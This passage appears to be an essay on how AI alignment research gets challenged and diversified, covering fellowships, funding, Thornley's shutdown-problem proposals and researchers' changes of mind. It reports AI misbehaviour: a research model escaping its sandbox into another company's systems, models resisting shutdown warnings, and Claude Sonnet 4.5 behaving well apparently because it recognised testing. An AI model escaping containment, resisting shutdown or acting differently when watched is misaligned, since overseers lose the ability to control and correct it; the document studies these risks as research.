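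The rules on who can overrule the reviewers are less reassuring. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as it stood in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may still examine decisions at each stage under the 2026 arrangements, with the board committee supervising. The group does have the final word when staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public, but that power applies after something has gone wrong.

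OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitoring detected a research model with limited internet access. It used the time to find the cause and add further barriers. Because the safeguards changed, the halt reached the fourth level of effect. It shows that OpenAI will stop work after an incident, but not that a reviewer's argument could have brought about the same pause beforehand.

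The same is true of the outside investigations that followed a more serious breach in July, when an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research each published an independent report on it. OpenAI was already convinced that the danger was real because of the breach, so neither group had to persuade it.

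### Access, independence and the power to delay

| Critic | Who chose the critic | What the critic could see | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's reviewers | Open Philanthropy | The full argument, and answers from its author | None; the draft was already public |
| Conjecture's anonymous critics | Themselves | Public work and private conversations | None, beyond discouraging applicants and funders |
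| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Anthropic | Internal models and methods | No documented case |
| METR, on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Public material and what Anthropic supplied | None; the model was already in use |
| OpenAI's safety reviewers | OpenAI | Internal evidence on the model and its safeguards | A failed review can stop a model, but leaders could reject the advisory group's advice under the 2025 rules |

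The critics who were freest to disagree had no power to stop the work they criticised. That power belongs to reviewers employed by the company they are reviewing. Companies have some good reasons to keep it from outsiders, since they can't show everyone the inside of an unreleased model and a hostile critic with a veto could block work indefinitely. But outsiders could have some power without having a veto. OpenAI already has outside organisations test its most capable models before public release. If it also had to publish an answer to their objections before going ahead, an outsider could delay a project by days or weeks but couldn't end it.

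Such a rule would work better for models than for research agendas. Safety reviewers judge whether one model is safe enough, given the company's methods, and a company could approve a dozen models without anyone asking whether those methods share a false assumption. Garfinkel and Wallace did question the assumptions behind Carlsmith's report, but no project was on hold pending their answer. An organisation that wanted its agenda's assumptions questioned could ask outside reviewers to do it before renewing the agenda's budget, when it has to decide anyway whether the work should continue.

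## Recruiting people expected to think differently

Reviewers can cast doubt on an agenda's assumptions, but someone still has to build an alternative. Recruitment programmes look for people who might do so. They have to reach people outside the field's usual circles, teach them the alignment problem without teaching them the usual approach to it, and pay them until their own approach works or fails. The teaching is difficult because nearly everyone qualified to explain the problem already favours a particular answer. The pay matters because a dissenter in Zollman's model protects the group only while she keeps running her own trials.

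### Refine

In 2022 Conjecture hosted Refine, a three-month incubator for conceptual researchers, who work out what the alignment problem is and what could count as a solution. Adam Shimi, who ran it, hoped participants would leave with radically different research agendas of their own. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, paid for it.

Conjecture selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. Five people started in August: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. They spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers justify their claims. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed each idea's assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and then either developed it or wrote it up and moved on.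 Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, looking for merit and faults in almost any approach, so that participants wouldn't absorb one researcher's outlook.

Participants still encountered the field's usual answers. Before the programme began, they read essays by five established researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Hubinger. Five established researchers also agreed to judge some of the output, and two of them, Hubinger and John Wentworth, had written essays on the reading list. A participant who thought all five essays missed the point might have had trouble impressing the judges. Only one participant was fairly new to alignment, while two knew the field well and two had thought about the problem a lot on their own.

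In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from existing ideas. Another was still developing an idea, one had found a gap in how the field recruits and organises people, and one wanted more training first. The five participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

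Shimi blamed three things. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and related communities, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. He had not selected hard enough for people ready to work alone, and each participant lacked something they needed, such as a tolerance for the insecurity of independent research. He also thought the programme should have begun with a tour of current research and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment. That might have produced better researchers sooner, but it would also have shown them even more of the usual answers at the start.

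One reader who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought his measure was too harsh. The reader argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, and that variations on existing approaches would be the most common kind of success. Another suggested asking established researchers whether they thought the participants were on their way to something new. The arithmetic supports the first reader. If each participant had a 10% chance of founding a radically different agenda, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five would succeed. Zero successes out of five is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 45%.

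Shimi also scored the programme only a few weeks after it ended. Leake later founded Orthogonal, a small alignment research group. PIBBSS, a fellowship programme, credits Gietelink Oldenziel, who later became its adviser, with finding the mathematician Daniel Murfet and so starting developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. There is no evidence that Refine caused either outcome, and PIBBSS has an interest in praising its adviser. But finding Murfet may have done more to diversify research agendas than anything the five wrote that autumn.

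By then Shimi had come to doubt the goal of training people to invent agendas. He argued that it leaves them to work out what solving alignment would take. He had a plan for studying that question directly and thought most other organisers were better than he was at running programmes. He did not plan a second cohort. MATS, a programme that places newcomers with established researchers, was already growing, though he doubted that it would reach people with very different backgrounds.

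### A month without deliverables

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, did not require an agenda or any output from its thirty participants, most of whom had a scientific or technical background. Its organisers believe that programmes which require results within months push newcomers towards problems they can already state clearly, and away from asking whether the field has the right concepts.

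The participants didn't believe the organisers at first, and tried to guess what they secretly wanted. AFFINE reports that the organisers solved this by saying outright that they wanted ambitious theory, no experiments, and nothing participants could make much headway on in a month. They also relied less on mentors than Refine did. Nineteen mentors, including Ngo and Linsefors, gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from one another, using an app to offer explanations of topics they understood.

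Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. They enjoyed it and think it affected them, but the ratings don't measure whether they now think differently from the field or from each other. Thirty people who spend a month teaching one another could easily end up with the same view. A simple check would be to ask each participant to write down the most important unsolved problem, privately, before and after the seminar, and see whether the answers became more varied.

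AFFINE's organisers also wanted to pass on their own view that the field has not yet found its basic concepts and that much current work avoids the hard problem of aligning superintelligence. They plan to open the next curriculum with the hard problems. Their position is heterodox at companies that train models, but it is an old one in alignment, close to what Yudkowsky argued in 2021. AFFINE therefore seems better suited to preserving an unfashionable approach than to finding a new one.

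### PIBBSS and the sciences of natural intelligence

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) in 2021. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence but keeps the old name for its fellowship. It brings in researchers who study intelligent behaviour in brains, animals, markets or institutions and pairs most of them with an alignment researcher for about three months.

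| Year | Fellows | Who came | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20, with 14 mentors | Mainly philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists and biologists | Interesting progress by 6 to 10 fellows, but too little of it written up |
| 2023 | 18, with 11 mentors | Typically late PhD students and postdocs, with about three more years of research experience | Better research output and more lasting moves into AI risk |
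| 2024 | 12 listed projects | More senior again, including an assistant professor of mathematics | More publishable work and more on present-day machine learning |

PIBBSS has since grown, and counted more than 73 alumni in 2026. That year it ran a summer cohort in London and then its first winter cohort, with about 20 researchers, in Cape Town. It now invites people from fields including linguistics, media studies and the humanities.

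PIBBSS was much better than Refine at reaching outsiders. In 2022, 121 people applied for the 20 places. Six of the fellows had almost no prior exposure to AI risk, and ten more had heard of it but hadn't followed the technical discussion. But PIBBSS did poorly at reaching legal and political theorists and theoretical sociologists, groups Shimi had also missed. The gap persisted in 2023, when most projects drew on natural systems and few on social ones. That gap matters if, for example, the important failures come from how companies and governments use AI.

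How well the teaching worked depended on the subject. Before the first fellowship, the recruits spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. Some then worked on the theory of agency, complex systems, or the nature of minds, which are close to what philosophers and physicists already study, and about half of these projects gained momentum. Fellows who tried to apply evolutionary theory or statistical physics to the training of modern AI had a harder time, because they first had to work out which concepts in one field corresponded to which in the other. The projects that succeeded in this more mainstream area tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

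Some of the teaching went from fellows to mentors. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* quotes a mentor in the 2023 cohort who reported in the final survey learning a theorem that a fellow had proved about when an agent would choose to keep its own decision rule, as well as an example of a decision in which Bayesian models are always overconfident. This is one mentor's self-report, but it is better evidence than a comment that the summer was stimulating, because it names specific things the mentor hadn't known.

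### New problems or extra hands

The 2024 cohort included an interpretability project that its mentor called "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", a rating that PIBBSS quotes as a key outcome. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, how a neural network computes its answers, and many alignment researchers already worked on it. The mentor thus judged that a recruit from another discipline had done better than most papers in an established agenda. This is a good return on a summer's funding, but the rating measures how well the newcomer met the insiders' standards, and a paper that rejected those standards might have been rated lower.

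By a rough count, five of the twelve projects listed for 2024 studied the training or internal workings of neural networks. Two developed mathematical or conceptual theories of causes and goals, and one combined language models with automated planning to give safety guarantees. Three brought questions from outside the field: whether cooperation can evolve culturally among language models, how to look for consciousness in them, and whether information-theoretic measures of emergence could help evaluate safety. The remaining fellow was a journalist doing background research. Most of the scientists therefore brought new methods to problems the field already had.

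A new method can still challenge an assumption. Matthew Clarke moved to interpretability from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate "features". He found that some features appear together far more often than they would by chance. This challenges a belief within the agenda that features are independent, but not its basic assumption that understanding a network's internals is a route to making it safe. By Dung and Mai's reasoning, better interpretability methods would all still fail if that assumption were false.

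Gabriel Weil, a law professor in the 2023 cohort, brought a problem that the field had mostly neglected. A company can't pay compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't discourage it from taking that risk. Weil proposed strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it wasn't careless, and punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of harm in an incident that had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion instead. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $100 million, so a court could add that sum to the damages. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster, even if nobody had solved the technical alignment problem. Estimating that one-in-10,000 figure in court would be very hard. But the approach doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI systems will behave, so it would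 fail under different conditions from most technical agendas.

PIBBSS also began hosting affiliates for six months or longer, and its best-known result came from that programme. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, took computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember to predict well, and applied it to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Suppose a hidden process with three states produces a stream of symbols. An ideal predictor tracks how probable each state is, and each set of three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Shai and his colleagues trained a transformer on such a stream and found the same pattern of points in its internal activity. Shai founded the organisation Simplex to develop the approach. Ammann called the project a good example of what PIBBSS could do, but noted that the ideas were already fairly mature.

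In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He valued it as a home for "weird ideas" and feared that it was moving towards mainstream interpretability. Ammann, who had stepped down as its leader that June, replied that she had been unhappy with the output of the first two years. She argued that researchers could not tell whether they were making progress if they never tested their theories against data. She wanted machine-learning projects to make up 10 to 15% of a cohort and would begin to worry if they exceeded 20%. A mentor who worked on interpretability argued that the programme accepted people whom more selective ones would reject, and that such people might bring unusual ideas to interpretability.

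Judging by the 2024 project list, the cohort had already passed Ammann's limit, although a philosopher can study a language model without being a machine-learning specialist. Her point about data is strong. In Zollman's example, doctors learn nothing about a drug they never prescribe. But the easiest data to get come from today's language models, so a theory about some other kind of AI will look unproductive next to one about transformers. The organisers seem to have noticed this problem, because their 2025 plans included a better balance of technical and theoretical work.

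Lucas Teixeira, who took over PIBBSS's research and had earlier helped run Refine, said that mentors made the final decisions on admission to the summer fellowship. A heterodox applicant therefore needed at least one established researcher to think the proposal was worth a summer's work. A partial remedy is to let some fellows work without a mentor, which PIBBSS did with a handful of fellows in 2023 and thought worked well.

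### Philosophers at the Center for AI Safety

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, hosted about a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Speakers at the fellowship included Shah and Krueger on AI, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan.

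According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows produced eighteen papers. Several challenged ideas that alignment researchers often took for granted. J. Dmitri Gallow questioned instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power and self-preservation because both help achieve it. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built around language models make a catastrophe less likely. Goldstein also worked on AI systems that would want to be shut down, and William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe.

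The fellows already had their own training and careers, and they could publish in philosophy journals whether or not alignment researchers liked the results. This probably made it easier for them to disagree. It also meant they could have a successful fellowship without affecting anyone who builds AI. The fellowship led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* and $50,000 for a workshop linking philosophers with technical researchers. These suggest that AI safety became a more normal subject in philosophy, but they don't show that technical researchers changed their minds.

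### The career of one idea about shutdown

One fellow's idea did get as far as experiments. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, worked on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley first proved how hard this is for an ordinary agent. In a 2023 draft with three theorems, he considered an agent that can leave the button alone, press it, or make pressing less likely. He made six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will interfere whenever it has a preference between what it expects to happen if the button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. For example, if it can achieve more by staying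 on, it will prevent the button from being pressed.

Thornley's solution was to give the agent no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. This differs from valuing the two equally, because then a tiny bonus for either one would decide the choice. He wanted the agent to be like someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music, and still can't if the lawyer's salary rises by a dollar. The agent would still have preferences between runs of the same length, so it could do useful work.

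Suppose someone will shut an agent down either early or late, with equal probability. The agent collects 10 coins if the shutdown is early and 30 if it is late. It can spend one coin to disable part of the shutdown button, which raises the chance of a late shutdown to 90%.

| | Leaves the button alone | Pays to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Coins if shut down early | 10 | 9 |
| Coins if shut down late | 30 | 29 |
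| Expected coins | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27 |

An agent that maximises expected coins will resist shutdown, since 27 is more than 20. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Resisting would leave it one coin worse off at both lengths, so it does not interfere with the button.

The proposal was heterodox because it rejected a common belief among alignment researchers that a capable AI would have complete preferences, meaning that it could rank any two outcomes or value them equally. They thought an agent with gaps in its preferences could be led into bad trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell made an objection of this sort to Thornley's plan. *Invulnerable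 Incomplete Preferences*, written by a participant in MATS's summer 2023 programme, answers it with several theorems. The basic reply is that an agent that remembers giving up A can refuse A− without filling the gap in its preferences.

Thornley entered the proposal in a contest called the AI Alignment Awards, then posted an updated version, *The Shutdown Problem*, for alignment researchers. He later replaced that version too. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the proposal further. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Thornley proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, lead an agent to ignore how likely each trajectory length is when it makes decisions, as in the coin example.

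*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tr ​ains such an agent by changing the reward. The agent plays a series of games on a grid, collecting coins, and can sometimes make a game last longer. Its reward depends on the share of coins it collects out of those available in a game of that length, so a long game isn't automatically worth more. The reward also shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. With a discount of 0.9 per repeat, an agent that has played three short games and one long one would earn 0.9³, or 73%, of the normal reward for another short game and 90% for another long one. The agent earns the most over a series by collecting coins efficiently and choosing each length about equally often, and simple agents learned to do both.

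These grid worlds are very different from the settings in which a language model writes software. Cullen and colleagues later tested the approach with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. The philosopher David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, discusses their tests in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of the whole line of work. He argues that such solutions reduce performance too much. The coin example suggests one possible drawback, which is that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't do so to avoid an accidental shutdown either, even in the middle of important work.

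Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the cost. In one study he examines, thirteen leading models were warned of a shutdown, and three of them kept working through it between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then found that clearer shutdown instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. None of these tasks involved a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks they reveal little about how a system would act in one. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to the reassuring results. Obeying clear instructions in a mathematics exercise doesn't show that a far more capable agent would obey them when it had a lot to lose.

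Some other researchers have taken up the idea or a similar one. Four people joined Thornley on the grid experiments, and the MATS participant spent part of a summer proving theorems in its defence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also applies incomplete preferences to the shutdown problem, and lists almost the same three requirements as Thornley. Its set-up differs in that the AI is unsure what a person wants and receives shutdown instructions from them. The similarity doesn't show how much the paper drew on Thornley's work.

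So the idea reached the fourth level of effect on a small scale, because people did research they would probably not have done without it. No AI company appears to have adopted the method. It is unclear how much the fellowship contributed to this research. In February 2023, early in the fellowship year, Thornley published a draft called *There are No Coherence Theorems*, which attacked the belief about complete preferences. He had probably begun the work before the fellowship. The fellowship may have helped most by giving an academic who already disagreed the time to develop an alternative. Thorstad's paper also cites Gallow and another 2023 fellow, Nathaniel Sharadin, as critics of instrumental convergence, so philosophers, at least, were still using the fellows' work three years later.

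### Paying disciplines to work on alignment

Few academics will leave a university post for a three-month fellowship, so another approach is to pay them to work on alignment where they are. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made an early case for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were interested in debate between AI systems, which works only if the people judging it can tell good arguments from bad ones. AI systems of the time could not argue well, so Irving and Askell proposed studying this with humans as the debaters too. Running such experiments took skills that most machine-learning researchers lacked and social scientists had.

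Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 the institute launched a much larger effort, the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute wrote separate lists of research problems for disciplines including cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due that summer.

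The fund's first 60 projects averaged at most £450,000 each, and a grant of that size can pay for a team for a year or more. PIBBSS, by comparison, needs roughly $30,000 for one more fellow. The fund's recipients can also stay in their departments, where colleagues don't share alignment's assumptions and can tell them when an argument would look weak in their field.

But the institute's staff chose the problems. A complexity theorist who applies may find a new way to make debate work, but will have less reason to ask whether debate is the right method. Irving and Askell's call had the same limit, since they asked social scientists to test an agenda that machine-learning researchers had designed. The money will probably bring new methods to alignment faster than new problems. The institute could test this by setting aside some of the fund for projects that fit none of its lists and having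 reviewers from the applicants' disciplines choose them.

### Money after the programme

Programmes for newcomers have found substantial funding. Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $239,000 to PIBBSS's fellowship, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records a further $1,686,290 in April 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $1 million the same year, nearly all of it matching money from Jaan Tallinn, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*. Some funders also choose the research topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a track within the fellowship for work on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

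Funding is harder to get for what a recruit does next. Kidd estimated that people who connect theory with experiment and start new approaches need 12 to 24 months of development, but MATS lasts ten weeks and PIBBSS's fellowship about three months. He also thought that the large safety funders had moved towards applied research, which would leave newcomers who have untested theories with few places to apply. Grants can also be small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Leake's Orthogonal $55,000 in July 2023, roughly what PIBBSS spends on one affiliate for six months.

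The founder of Coordinal Research made a similar complaint after the start-up closed in 2026. Coordinal had tried to build a system that would run AI safety experiments automatically. It raised $125,000 in 2025 and later asked for $1 million from Coefficient Giving, which declined, citing too little research experience. The founder concluded that non-profit funders favour research credentials and projects that people already agree are worth backing, while investors favour ordinary security products. If so, both would mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway.

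Coordinal's history is weak evidence for this. The founder admitted to attempting too much, parted from two co-founders and showed the work to almost nobody, while AI companies were building similar tools faster. Automating safety research isn't a heterodox idea either, so a funder could have rejected the application without rejecting an unusual view. But requiring relevant research experience does put people who change fields at the greatest disadvantage, because their credentials are in another subject.

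Programmes could shift some of their own money to supporting people after the fellowship. PIBBSS estimates that an additional fellow costs about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six. Leaving out overheads, the $600,000 needed for a cohort of 20 fellows would support three affiliates for two years. A programme that mainly wants more alignment researchers should fund the cohort. If it wants a new agenda, it might run a cohort every other year and spend the savings on the three fellows whose ideas fit existing agendas least, provided they can say what result would make them stop.

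## Changes of mind that researchers have documented, and their causes

The organisers of a debate, prize or fellowship usually look for changes of mind that followed it. One can also start with people who have said in print that they changed their view or agenda, and ask why. This makes it easier to notice causes other than organised activities.

Four checks help to identify what caused a researcher to change their mind. The proposed cause has to come before the change. The researcher should credit it, preferably in something written at the time. If it was a criticism, it should have identified the flaw that the researcher later acted on. There should also be some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway, which is the hardest check to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the proposed cause.

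### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk probably moved more money than any other in the field. He co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. In 2007 he met people who told him about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013). Their ideas fascinated him, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to make them.

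In 2010 he thought that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and he said he might change his mind in either direction (GiveWell, 2010). He debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn the following year in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn quoted an AI developer at Google who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky, but this endorsement evidently didn't resolve their disagreement.

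In 2012, Karnofsky set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He believed he might have found the counterargument that experts had not supplied. The institute seemed to assume that powerful AI would be an agent, which acts on its own. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. None of the institute's supporters had given him a good reason to expect agents, and friends in technical jobs found the tool idea intuitive.

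Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and replied that most of the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but never properly answered in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky later agreed that it had improved its operations and dealt with some of his criticisms. But he had noted in 2012 that fairly new leaders were trying to fix some of the flaws, so he may have sped up the reforms without starting them.

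Karnofsky's own change took about three years. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* contains his full account, and *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises it for a wider audience. He wrote that the "most dramatic update" came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

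Since the book's arguments were mostly familiar to him, it was the reaction that gave him new evidence. Experts might not bother to answer an obscure institute even if they have a good answer, but they have more reason to answer a famous book. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 80% sure the experts have a strong counterargument. If they have one, there is a 20% chance that it fails to appear after the book comes out. If they don't, there is a 90% chance that nothing convincing appears. When nothing does, the 80% should fall to

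(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

The dates suggest that personal contact mattered even earlier. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In June 2014, shortly before the book came out, he was already guessing that people were neglecting a problem they might be able to help with. The book's reception and reports from a conference in early 2015 then strengthened the view he was moving towards.

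Karnofsky was also still talking to MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked MIRI's leaders who was working on what. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser said that his last guess about Karnofsky's views had apparently been wrong. After years of contact, MIRI still didn't have an accurate picture of its best-known critic. Karnofsky's account of how he changed his mind about AI doesn't mention either conversation.

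Technical progress undermined his argument about tools more directly. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than he had thought. Deep learning also produced systems that were hard to inspect, whereas he had imagined a tool whose reasoning people could follow.

By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks from AI, so he could infer little from academics' silence about them. This change of mind led Open Philanthropy to help fund a round of AI safety grants that year, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. Elon Musk had also begun giving money, so alignment research would have had some support without Karnofsky, but perhaps much less.

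A less charitable reading of the same history is that Karnofsky adopted the beliefs of a social circle he was joining and found arguments for them afterwards. He says that he was also becoming more positive about effective altruists, and so more inclined to trust arguments associated with them. The dated documents from 2010 to 2014 don't rule this reading out, but they make it less plausible, because they show him testing a specific guess about experts and gradually finding it wrong.

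### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

By 2023, mechanistic interpretability had prominent critics inside AI safety. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that researchers should judge their tools by whether they help with practical engineering tasks and compare them with rival methods. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French safety researcher, disputed nearly every account of how interpretability would make AI safer, and thought it was attracting too much of the talent in AI safety.

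Google DeepMind's interpretability team continued to work on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to extract readable "features". The team's two main goals, as described in a 2024 progress update, were to scale the autoencoders to larger models and to understand them better.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all members of that team, reported a test of whether these features were useful. They built detectors for prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on jailbreaks and other disguises held out of the training data. They expected a detector that used only a few readable features to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up coincidences in its training examples.

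The results were the opposite. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity directly, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. In case the autoencoders had lacked relevant examples, the team also trained them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

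Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but said it was not enough by itself to change direction. They also cited parallel projects with poor results in other kinds of probing, in making models forget information and in steering model behaviour. They decided to give research on the autoencoders lower priority but keep using them to explore puzzling behaviour.

The parallel evidence was not all independent, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shares two of its five authors with the DeepMind report. But the researchers had little reason to want a negative result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team writes that it "really wanted SAEs to win", and that the autoencoders kept looking promising until the team tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare them with.

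Neither the March summary nor its explanation of the decision credits Casper or Segerie. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a bigger change and credited more people. The team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and check its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real problem. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

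In the acknowledgements, Casper, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and several others are listed as people who had made these points earlier and influenced the team. Segerie isn't on the list. The team especially thanks Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, "for being right about many of these points well before we were".

Casper's criticism passes the check on naming the flaw, since the team adopted much the same standard that he had proposed. But the team also wrote that without studying proxy tasks, it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about the autoencoders with any confidence. The critics and Shah probably helped persuade the team that such tests were the right ones, and it then moved to other work because of the results. It now thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 if it had used proxy tasks from the start. If so, it lost a good part of a year by not acting on the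 criticism sooner.

### What else could have caused the pivot

The team would probably have changed course eventually without these particular critics. One commenter on its announcement had described a similar move almost a year earlier. AI models had also begun to behave in ways that gave interpretability researchers more urgent things to study.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best method used a direction found from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

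Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this example and said it had influenced his thinking. But Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, six months after his team had made the autoencoders a lower priority, so the example can't have caused that decision. The written announcement says that the team's beliefs are based on lessons from many projects and don't depend on this case. Speakers tend to pick vivid examples of a change, and an audience can easily mistake such an example for the cause.

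### Was the team right to change?

Later evidence supports the team's doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data with known true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Giving up full reverse-engineering is harder to assess. Nanda told Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Richard Ngo objected to how the DeepMind team chose its work, arguing that people can rarely predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Darwin working only on ideas he expected to be useful within ten years. The team had already said that some researchers should still follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. Its own members disagree about the right balance.

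Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, changed his mind in the opposite direction. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. After months of new experiments, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. He blames mostly fixable problems in the older models and weak tools for studying them. In image models with improved designs, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer.

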